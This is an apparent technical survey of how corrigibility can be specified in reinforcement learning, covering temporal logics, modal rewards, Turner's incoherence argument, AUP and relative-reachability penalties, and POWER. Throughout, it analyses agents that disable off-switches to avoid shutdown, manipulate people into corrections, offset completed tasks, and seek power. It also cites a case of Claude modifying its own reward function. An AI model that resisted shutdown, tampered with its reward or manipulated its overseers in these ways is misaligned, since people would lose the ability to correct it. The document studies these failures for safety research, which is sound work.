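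CTL also cannot express some properties that LTL can. Suppose a robot runs well except for at most one fault, which could happen at any time and which engineers would then repair. On every path, the robot eventually runs well forever, which is written FG well in LTL. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG well, is false, because on the path where the fault never happens, the robot never reaches a state from which a fault is impossible. Kfoury reports that no CTL formula expresses FG p, and Lamport proved the corresponding result for his own branching-time logic.

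Emerson and Halpern's *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* responded to Lamport with the language CTL\*, which allows an A or an E in front of any linear-time formula and so contains both the linear-time and branching-time logics. Lamport had already argued against combined systems on the grounds that a logic should hide irrelevant details, so more expressive power isn't always better. For corrigibility the extra power seems worth having, because a designer may want to require both that shutdown always stays possible and that a robot which people keep asking to stop eventually does. Of the two logics, only branching-time can state the first requirement and only linear-time the second.

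### Rewards and the transition function

An ordinary reward R(s, a) has a related limitation, since the return of a path depends only on what happens along it. Skalse and Abate therefore define a *modal reward function* R(s, a, τ), where τ is the environment's transition function. The same action in the same state may then receive different rewards in two environments, depending on what is possible in each. One of their examples gives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't get back to where it started. A modal reward for the robot could give 1 for working and subtract a penalty for any action that may lead to a state from which Off is unreachable.

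They distinguish two ways an ordinary reward might match a modal one. The rewards are *contingently equivalent* given τ if they rank all policies in the same order in that environment, and *robustly equivalent* if they do so in every environment with the same states and actions. A modal reward is *vacuous* if some ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it, in which case its dependence on τ makes no real difference.

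Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to it.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it.

The first part holds because, once τ is fixed, the modal reward depends only on the state and action, so it is an ordinary reward. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous".

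Because the second part is true almost by definition, the theorem is only interesting if the tasks people care about are not vacuous. Keeping shutdown possible is not. Suppose a robot chooses between an east room and a west room and then stays there. Each room has a lever that the robot can pull. In one building only the east lever turns the robot off, and in another building only the west lever does. Compare two policies:

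- go east and work forever;
- go west and work forever.

Neither policy touches a lever, so each produces the same path in both buildings, and any ordinary reward must give it the same value in both. An ordinary reward therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings. It cannot express a task that requires Off to stay reachable, because that task ranks going east above going west in the first building and below it in the second.

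In this example the robot holds the lever. A human's button is harder to fit into the theorem, because an MDP treats everything the agent doesn't choose as chance. If the human presses with some positive probability, a working button changes how often the robot turns off, so an ordinary reward can differ between a working button and a broken one. If the probability is zero, then according to τ the button never leads to Off. Skalse and Abate note a related problem with the instruction never to enter a state where the agent could not receive feedback. They say this instruction only makes sense with more than one agent. If the model gives the human actions of their own, τ can describe what a press *would* do even when the human never presses, and the argument about the two buildings also applies to buttons.

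### A penalty that works in one environment

When a press is a chance event, its probability is part of τ. The robot-and-switch model then gives a simple example of a reward that works in one environment and fails in another.

With the discount factor still at 0.9, a penalty of 4 lowers the value of disconnecting from 9 to 5. Working is worth 5.26 at a press probability of 0.1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot moves to a site where the press probability is 0.3, the value of working falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 2.70. Disconnecting is still worth 5, so the penalty fails to stop the robot from disconnecting the switch at the site where people more often want to stop it.

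A larger penalty would fix this. Working is worth at least 1 however often people press, so any penalty above 8 is enough at this discount factor. The more serious problem is that the same action can have different effects at different sites. At one site the robot may need to disconnect the switch for maintenance while the human still has a working fuse, and a penalty that large then prevents useful work for no benefit. At another site the robot may be able to lock the control-room door, which the penalty doesn't cover. A modal reward would penalize whichever action removes the last way to reach Off.

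Skalse and Abate argue that contingent equivalence is inadequate in practice, because someone has to list all the states from which the protected state is reachable. They consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments that the designer doesn't know. The main obstacle may be obtaining a model of the environment. A backward search can produce the list automatically from a finite model, but nobody has a complete model for a robot in an ordinary building.

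They also sketch a way to learn some modal tasks without a model. The agent learns an estimate, V, of how well it could do at a second task if it tried, such as returning to its starting state. They multiply the agent's reward for its main task by tanh(V), which is zero when V is zero and approaches 1 as V grows. In this example, the agent gets no reward for its main task in a state from which it could not return. It can learn V from experience gathered while doing something else, using an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

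Skalse and Abate left implementing and testing this method to future work. They worry that the agent may neglect the parts of the environment it needs to learn about, and the estimates converge only if it keeps exploring. This would be awkward for the robot, which would have to disconnect the switch many times to learn what is possible afterward. A simulator is the natural place to do this, but the estimates would then describe the options in the simulator, which may differ from the real ones.

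### Orderings and optimal policies

Theorem 3 is about orderings of policies. If the designers only want one particular policy to be optimal, an ordinary reward is enough, provided that the policy is deterministic and stationary (it picks one action in each state, whatever happened before). Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action, so any departure from the policy reduces the reward.

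This weakens the theorem less than it may seem to. A reward of 0 for working and −1 for disconnecting makes it optimal to leave the switch alone, even if τ changes, but the designers have to know which action is right in each state before they write the reward. In the example with two buildings, the right room depends on the building, so a reward that always favours going east is wrong in one of them.

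The ordering also matters when training doesn't find the optimal policy, as is usual in complex environments. Suppose the robot can also ring a bell, which is harmless but achieves nothing. Under the reward above, a robot that disconnects the switch once and then works forever scores −1, while one that rings the bell at every turn scores about −5.26 at a press probability of 0.1. An imperfect training process that compares the two will favour the robot that disconnected its switch, although the optimal policy is what the designers wanted.

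Skalse and Abate show that the set of policies a reward makes optimal must consist of all the policies that choose from some permitted list of actions in each state. A reward therefore cannot express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of them. They also prove that, outside some degenerate cases, no ordinary reward expresses a lexicographic objective, in which one reward has strict priority over another.

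### Other ways to write an objective

Designers can specify objectives with formalisms other than LTL and ordinary rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first formalism can express every policy ordering that the second can, assuming finite environments and stationary policies.

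The table gives some of the limits they found. In this comparison, an LTL objective scores a policy by the probability that the policy produces a path satisfying the formula.

| Formalism | How it scores or ranks policies | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Markov) rewards | average discounted reward | a sudden jump in value after a tiny change in policy |
| Limit average rewards | average reward per step in the long run | a preference that depends only on early steps |
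| LTL | probability that the formula is true | a strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Functions from trajectories to reals | average of any score for whole paths | indifference once a path's probability passes a threshold |
| Generalised outer multi-objective RL | any ranking based on several average discounted rewards | a preference between policies that differ only in states they never visit |

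The first limit concerns requirements such as "never disconnect the switch". Suppose nobody presses the button and the robot disconnects the switch with a small probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, the requirement is certain to hold. If ε is one in a million, the robot eventually disconnects the switch with probability 1, so the LTL score falls from 1 to 0. A discounted reward changes only slightly, because most of the possible disconnections are too far in the future to have much weight.

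If nobody ever presses the button, a robot that would obey a press and a robot that would ignore one may behave identically. The formalism in the last row is one of the most expressive in the comparison, but it cannot then rank either robot above the other. An arbitrary function from policies to numbers can, because it can depend on what each robot would do in states that never arise. However, Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the formalisms at the top of their ordering in general.

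Modal rewards are not among the 17. The comparison also tests expressive power one environment at a time, so a designer may write a new specification for each. The first part of Theorem 3 shows that ordinary rewards can express every modal task by that standard. A high place in the ordering is therefore not evidence that a single specification would keep its meaning when the robot moves to another building.

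### An agent that people want to redirect

Besides shutting a system down, people may want to correct it by giving it a new policy, and they may not know in advance which one. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asks whether a reward can make an agent accept this kind of correction.

His agent starts at location B and can move between A, B and C for ten steps. It is rewarded only for the state it ends in. At the first step it may choose "disable", after which nobody can correct it and it moves freely. If it does anything else, people correct it, and it must then follow their policy, which goes to A. The agent is *weakly corrigible* to this correction if at least one of its optimal policies leaves correction enabled, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

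Suppose the reward depends only on the final location. Correction leads to A, while disabling it lets the agent reach any of the three locations. Accepting correction is therefore optimal only if no location has a higher reward than A. If the three rewards are different, there are six ways to assign them, and A has the highest reward in two of them, which gives a bound of 1/3. Even when A has the highest reward, the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it could disable correction and walk to A by itself.

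If the reward also depends on whether people corrected the agent, there are four possible outcomes: A after correction, and A, B or C without it. Accepting correction is strictly optimal only if the first outcome has a higher reward than each of the other three, which is true of at most 1/4 of the ways to assign the rewards. With n locations, the same counting gives a bound of 1/n when the reward depends only on location and 1/(n + 1) when it also depends on correction. With 99 locations, both bounds are about 1%.

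These fractions treat every assignment of the rewards as equally likely, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer who wants the agent to end up at A could make A the best location, but TurnTrout points out that the correction would then be redundant, since the agent would go there without it. People want to be able to correct a system because they may have chosen the wrong goal.

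A more useful requirement is that the agent accept many different corrections. Suppose the corrections send it to locations A, B and C, and the reward depends only on location. Strict corrigibility to the correction that sends it to C requires C to have a higher reward than the best of A, B and C, which is impossible because C is one of them. Weak corrigibility to all three requires each location to have at least as high a reward as the others. The reward must then be constant, so every policy is optimal.

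If the reward may depend on correction, this environment can be solved by making every corrected outcome worth 2 and every uncorrected outcome worth 1. The agent then strictly prefers to accept any of the three corrections. But in another environment, where people leave the agent alone by default and it can manipulate them into correcting it, the agent gains 1 by manipulating them. Soares and colleagues found the same dilemma with the shutdown button.

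According to TurnTrout, the problem is that the reward fixes one ranking of final outcomes for all environments. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, preferences over lotteries over such outcomes satisfy certain axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that accepts correction in the first environment and avoids seeking it in the second would need to rank corrected outcomes above uncorrected ones only in the first. No single utility function over final outcomes can produce both rankings, and in this sense the demand is "VNM-incoherent".

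A commenter on the post proposed a third category of outcome, in which people have not corrected the agent but still could. Suppose this outcome is worth exactly as much as being corrected, and both are worth more than disabling correction. The agent then has no reason to disable correction and gains nothing by manipulating anyone. TurnTrout replied that some of its optimal policies still involve manipulation, so the agent doesn't meet the strict standard. This seems right, though an agent that is indifferent to manipulation would be considerably better than one that gains from it.

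The example also assumes that the correction is the same whatever the agent does. In reality, people might choose the correction in response to the state of the world. The more their corrections vary, the more likely one of them is to suit the agent's original goal, so the agent has less reason to disable correction. But it then has more reason to steer people towards that correction.

### Utilities over whole histories

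Koen Holtman, who had proposed a corrigible design of his own, replied that the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. In VNM theory, an outcome can be either the final state or the whole history of states and actions. If it is the whole history, a utility function can score an agent that disabled correction differently from one that didn't, even if both end in the same state. An ordinary MDP reward, which scores every step, is usually enough to make this distinction.

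For example, suppose A, B and C give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and disabling correction carries a penalty of 10. An agent that accepts a correction to A gets 1, while one that disables correction and goes to C gets 3 − 10 = −7. The agent is now strictly corrigible to all three corrections. If people would otherwise leave it alone, it gains nothing extra from being corrected, because it can reach C for a reward of 3, and no correction gives more. Manipulating people into a correction to C would also give 3, so the designers might want to penalize manipulation too.

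TurnTrout had anticipated this kind of solution and called it "a hacky prohibition", because it singles out the bad action without considering what people could otherwise have done. Holtman answered that the post may have shown hacky prohibitions are necessary. In his view, corrigibility expresses a preference about an agent's methods, so a function of the final state was never a suitable way to express it.

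Holtman is right that utilities over whole histories avoid the impossibility result, and TurnTrout says that he proved it only for this small environment. But the designers then have to name the forbidden actions, so the prohibition has the same weakness as the penalty on disconnecting the switch. It works if they have identified every action that removes people's control, but it may fail if they have missed one. Utilities over whole histories can also make almost any behaviour optimal, so we learn little about corrigibility from finding one that fits it. TurnTrout prefers to look for rewards that change with the environment's dynamics, as the reward in attainable utility preservation (AUP) does.

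### Reward as a goal

All these arguments treat the reward as the agent's goal and assume that the agent pursues it optimally. In May 2023 TurnTrout added a note to his post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that the post is "practically irrelevant to alignment". *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains why, focusing on policy-gradient methods, which use reward to strengthen the computations in a network that led to high reward. The trained network need not represent the reward or have it as a goal. If so, whether a reward expresses corrigibility might not determine whether the trained system is corrigible.

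In a later essay, TurnTrout stands by the claim that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. As evidence that trained systems don't mainly pursue reward for its own sake, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to seek it. Critics add that policy-gradient training may itself produce a network that learns and plans in order to get reward, so using this method doesn't rule out direct pursuit of reward.

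The caution weakens the bounds of 1/4 and 1/3 as predictions about trained systems, because those bounds count optimal policies. It doesn't affect the LTL proof or Theorem 3, which concern what a specification can express. It is also a reason for designers to test the finished system and its surroundings against AG EF off, or a version that gives the choice to the human, because such a test can be informative even if the system hasn't learned a similar goal.

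## Penalties for lost options

AG EF off is either true or false, so a robot in training cannot use it to learn that one way of doing a job closes off fewer options than another. A blanket rule against irreversible steps would also be too strict. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent asked to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is irreversible, so the rule forbids the omelette however much people want it. But the agent should not break a vase to save a few steps. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reduce the agent's reward by a penalty large enough to outweigh the saved steps but too small to outweigh the omelette.

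### Degrees of reachability

The graded version of "some path leads from x to y" is a number, R(x; y). It is the most an agent in state x could expect to earn if reaching y paid 1 and each step of delay shrank the payment:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. In a finite model, R is above zero exactly when EF y is true in x. If γᵣ = 0.99, delay also lowers R. A state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of about 0.00004, so a robot that stops 1,000 steps after a press counts as almost impossible to stop.

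The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is some baseline state that the agent should be able to get back to. This reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more at no further cost. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over every state x in the set of states S:

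d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the robot-and-switch model with γᵣ = 1 and some chance of a press, the robot can reach all three states from Connected, but only Disconnected once it has disconnected the switch. With Connected as the baseline, disconnecting makes two of the three states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3. If the average included only Off, the penalty would be 1 for disconnecting and 0 for leaving the switch alone, which is the yes-or-no property again.

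Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference on a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither route is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route whatever the baseline, while agents with relative reachability nearly always took the long one.

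### Attainable utility preservation

Being able to reach a state is only one kind of ability. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, …, which need not resemble what people actually want. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most value the agent could get for that goal if it took action a now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. The penalty adds up how far each of these values differs from what it would be if the agent did nothing (∅):

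Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the designer divides by a scaling term. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, it can be the total value available after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises a combined reward, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

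Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP) with one auxiliary goal per state and a penalty only for losses. It takes a lot of computation because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, whereas AUP requires only one value function per goal.

AUP is based on the hope that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will usually also keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have specified, so they can still correct their mistake. Smashing expensive equipment, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the equipment, probably including the right one. Turner and colleagues found some support for this hope. In their experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, which would be surprising if the values of different goals were unrelated.

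AUP is also a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense, because each Qᵢ depends on the environment's transition function. Designers therefore don't have to list the dangerous actions for each environment, but the agent needs good estimates of the Qᵢ.

### The baseline

A penalty for lost options compares the present state with a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, and may try to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable. Agents with relative reachability or an AUP-style penalty therefore took the dish off the belt.

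The inaction baseline compares the present with the state that would exist if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With this baseline, many of the agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting.

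AUP normally uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the step when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue later.

However, undoing an effect is sometimes the right thing to do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. With the original inaction baseline, it does have a reason.

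*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that neither baseline is satisfactory. People want the agent to undo what it did along the way, such as opening the door, but to keep the results the task was meant to achieve, such as the rescued vase. One proposed remedy keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would keep receiving reward after finishing, which gives it a new incentive to prevent shutdown.

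All these versions except the starting-state one also assume that doing nothing is a sensible default, which it isn't for an agent driving a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that doing nothing there leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than that default, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

### Losses or any change

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at what people want. Suppose the agent will be off at the next step if it does nothing. Being off is bad for almost every auxiliary goal, so preventing shutdown *raises* the agent's attainable utility. AUP penalizes this increase, whereas a penalty only for losses would be zero.

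AUP discourages improvements as well as harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system running a chemical plant that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. People would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Similarly, a penalty on the total mass of waste may penalise a small amount of poison less than a larger amount of oxygen. The designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect which changes matter, but they then have to specify much of what they value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

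### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back.
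- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agents used 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. Most agents had perfect models of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome. In Correction, that outcome is leaving the switch alone and never reaching the goal, because the agent cannot leave the switch alone and still reach the goal.

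| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP without a model or look-ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
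| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Relative reachability was at a disadvantage in these tests because Turner and colleagues ran it with an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's two design choices. The results are therefore better evidence for those choices than for using goals instead of states.

In the same off-switch test with a starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The strength of the penalty, λ, may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it separately for each agent and environment, trying values up to 300. Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67, and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

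A λ above 1 is unusable in these grids because the agent would never finish its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1 before it is multiplied by λ, and the reward for finishing is also 1.

### AUP and the robot's switch

The robot-and-switch model shows why AUP protected the switch in one small test and why it may not do so elsewhere. Suppose the robot has a "wait" action that gives no reward and leaves the switch alone, and AUP uses a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the machine is on. The discount factor is still 0.9, and it is the robot's turn.

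If the robot disconnects the switch, it can stay on forever, so its attainable utility is 10. If it waits and the human will certainly press the switch at the next step, it collects 1 for the present step and nothing afterwards, so its attainable utility is 1. The penalty for disconnecting is the difference, 9.

Now let the press probability be 0.1. If the robot waits, it collects 1 and has a 90% chance of another turn, when it could disconnect the switch and collect the full 10. Its attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The penalty for disconnecting now is only 0.9, because a robot that waits could still disconnect later. In general, the penalty is nine times the probability that the human presses at the next opportunity.

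The scaling term makes the difference larger, because it divides by 1 in the first case and by 9.1 in the second. Disconnecting the switch is worth 9 to the robot before the penalty. When a press is certain, leaving the switch alone is worth 1, so any λ above 0.89 protects it. When the probability of a press is 0.1, leaving the switch alone is worth 5.26, and λ has to exceed about 38 to protect it. Because the robot can never earn more than 10 in total, a λ that high would make it refuse any action, however useful, that changed its attainable utility by more than about a quarter.

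Turner and colleagues describe this problem as one of delayed effects. In their example, shutdown is two steps away and the agent could disable the switch at either step. Disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, instead of the intended 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor they used. Their remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares attainable utilities after those steps.

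This helps the robot considerably. If the human has nine chances to press the switch, the robot is still on afterward with probability 0.9⁹, or 0.39. Its attainable utility then averages 3.9 with the switch connected and 10 without, so the penalty for disconnecting rises from 0.9 to 6.1. With the scaling term unchanged, a λ of about 5.6 is enough.

People usually press an off-switch because of something the machine is doing. Suppose the human presses it with probability 0.1 after each step in which the robot works, and never while it waits. An idle robot then stays on forever, so waiting gives an attainable utility of 10. Disconnecting the switch also gives 10, so it has no penalty. The risk of a press lowers attainable utility to 9.1 when the robot works with the switch connected, so each such step has a penalty of 0.9 before scaling. AUP therefore makes disconnecting the switch more attractive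 than it was under the plain reward. Rollouts do not change this, because the robot is idle in them too.

AUP therefore supports shutdown when shutdown is already set to happen if the machine does nothing, as in the Correction grid. In practice, it is much more common for a human to want to keep the ability to intervene in case something goes wrong.

### Larger environments

These grids have a few dozen states. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test, relative reachability and AUP needed further research before use in environments with large, changing state spaces. SafeLife is a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward.

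Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a small network to compress its observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained only on the game's points.

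| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Points, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differs from its initial state led to fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts. On the last task, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually scored nothing. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in environments that change by themselves, where the choice of baseline also matters most.

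Turner and colleagues showed that a penalty on attainable utility can scale up while leaving the agent able to do its tasks. But they tested the agents on the levels they had trained them on, and none of the four tasks has an off-switch. The agent's behavior also remained sensitive to the penalty's strength, λ, and the agent stopped moving when they raised λ far enough.

The usual advice is to start with a high penalty weight λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a single reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. They expect this to be a particular problem in chaotic environments, where almost any movement eventually changes the weather. A strong penalty then prevents ordinary actions, while a weak one may not distinguish between causing a shower and causing a hurricane.

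### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper derives a similar measure from a simple assumption, that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent earns an extra reward for how well it could do an unknown future task from where it now stands:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and otherwise 1 − γ, which is treated as the chance that the task ends at each step. β sets the weight given to future tasks.

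By itself, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because a future task might involve the sushi. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that starts from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, its credit is the smaller of the two reachabilities, so it can't gain by keeping open an option that would have disappeared anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing then maximises the extra reward, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

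They compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the start. Besides the vase and box grids, they used puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start then has no incentive to avoid side effects, and it pushes boxes against the walls. With exact calculation, the future-task agent had no side effects in the vase, box and two-coin grids. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle, where a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for the other two agents. On the easier grids, the approximation was less reliable than exact calculation, with 0.12 to 0.53 side effects per episode.

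If doing nothing would lead to Off, the imagined second agent is off and can't do any other task, so the baseline gives the real agent no credit for staying on. But it also doesn't penalize the agent for preventing the shutdown, unless being off is itself one of the future tasks. Without that penalty, whether the agent prevents shutdown depends on its main reward, which stops at Off.

### Later work

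All these experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small reinforcement-learning agents. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) collected the AUP results and concluded that he had a way to reduce an agent's impact, but no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but drops attainable utility. Overman and Bayati note that AUP requires the designer to compute optimal value functions, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often bad outcomes occur. For AI agents built on language models, they replace the value functions with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. Their method raises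 λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, and they prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a target that the designer picks. On coding tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

This solves much of the practical problem with λ if the default action is safe and someone can tell afterwards whether an outcome was bad. It is less suited to protecting an off-switch, because a bound on the average rate allows occasional failures and an agent needs to disconnect its switch only once. Whether the method preserves the ability to correct the agent also depends on what the overseers look for, since their scores need not measure anyone's options.

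### Whose options?

AUP and relative reachability measure what the *agent* could do, so they can miss the options that people lose. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this objection to both, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes it to AUP and future tasks. If a robot locks a workshop and keeps the key, it can still get in and use every tool, so its attainable utility for any goal that involves the workshop barely changes. The penalty is close to zero, although the people who worked there have lost all those options.

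The same problem arises with the off-switch if we add the edge that lets the robot turn itself off in Disconnected. With γᵣ set to 0.99, the reachability of Off from Connected is 0.98, because the robot's fastest certain route is to disconnect the switch and then turn itself off. From Disconnected it needs only one step, so the reachability is 0.99. Disconnecting the switch therefore makes Off slightly more reachable, although the human can no longer bring it about. Relative reachability still penalises the robot for losing the state Connected, but by the same amount as for losing any other state.

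A defender of AUP can argue that the agent's abilities are a reasonable stand-in for people's options. If people can redirect the agent, they can have it do anything it is able to do, so a locked workshop matters little when the robot will open the door on request. Turner and colleagues reason similarly, but they add that people must remain able to implement the correction. The agent's abilities are a good stand-in only to the extent that people can do this, and AUP protects their ability to do so only in the narrow conditions described above. A penalty on gains in the agent's abilities might still keep it from becoming too powerful to correct. However, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that a penalty on the agent's own abilities can fail to cover the abilities of other machines it builds, a gap that undermines AUP more than it undermines relative reachability.

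One repair is to choose an auxiliary goal that directly concerns the human's control, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for each step the button works. If nobody is going to press the button, disconnecting the switch now lowers attainable utility from 10 to 1, a penalty of 9, whereas the old auxiliary goal gave no penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* allows for such a goal in an AUP-style term, as one part of a larger design. But this goal doesn't penalize a robot for locking the control-room door, because the button still works.

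A more general fix is to compute attainable utility for the human instead of the machine, which requires a model of what people can do and how they would respond. The machine's own attainable utility still helps predict its behaviour. Its average over many possible goals is the measure Turner and colleagues call POWER, which helps explain why so many goals give a machine a reason to keep its switch disconnected.

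## POWER and the machine's incentive to keep its own options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and a person who is tied up has little of it. Their measure, POWER, averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

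Here R is a reward function drawn from D, and V\*(s, γ) is the attainable utility for R, the value of the best policy from s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the difference into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

### A robot with three jobs

A small change to the robot-and-switch model gives a case that is easy to calculate. Suppose the human is about to press the button. The robot can accept this, which leads to Off, or disconnect the switch, which leads to Disconnected. From Disconnected it must choose job A, B or C and do it forever. The reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

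In Off the robot has no choice, so it gets the reward for Off, which averages 1/2. The POWER of Off is therefore 1/2. From Disconnected the robot takes the best of three jobs, and the largest of three such random rewards averages 3/4, so the POWER of Disconnected is 3/4. With n jobs it would be n/(n + 1).

If the robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, accepting shutdown is best when Off has a higher reward than all three jobs, which happens for 1/4 of the draws. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward from the step the robot spends in Disconnected also has a small effect, which raises the fraction to 27.5%.

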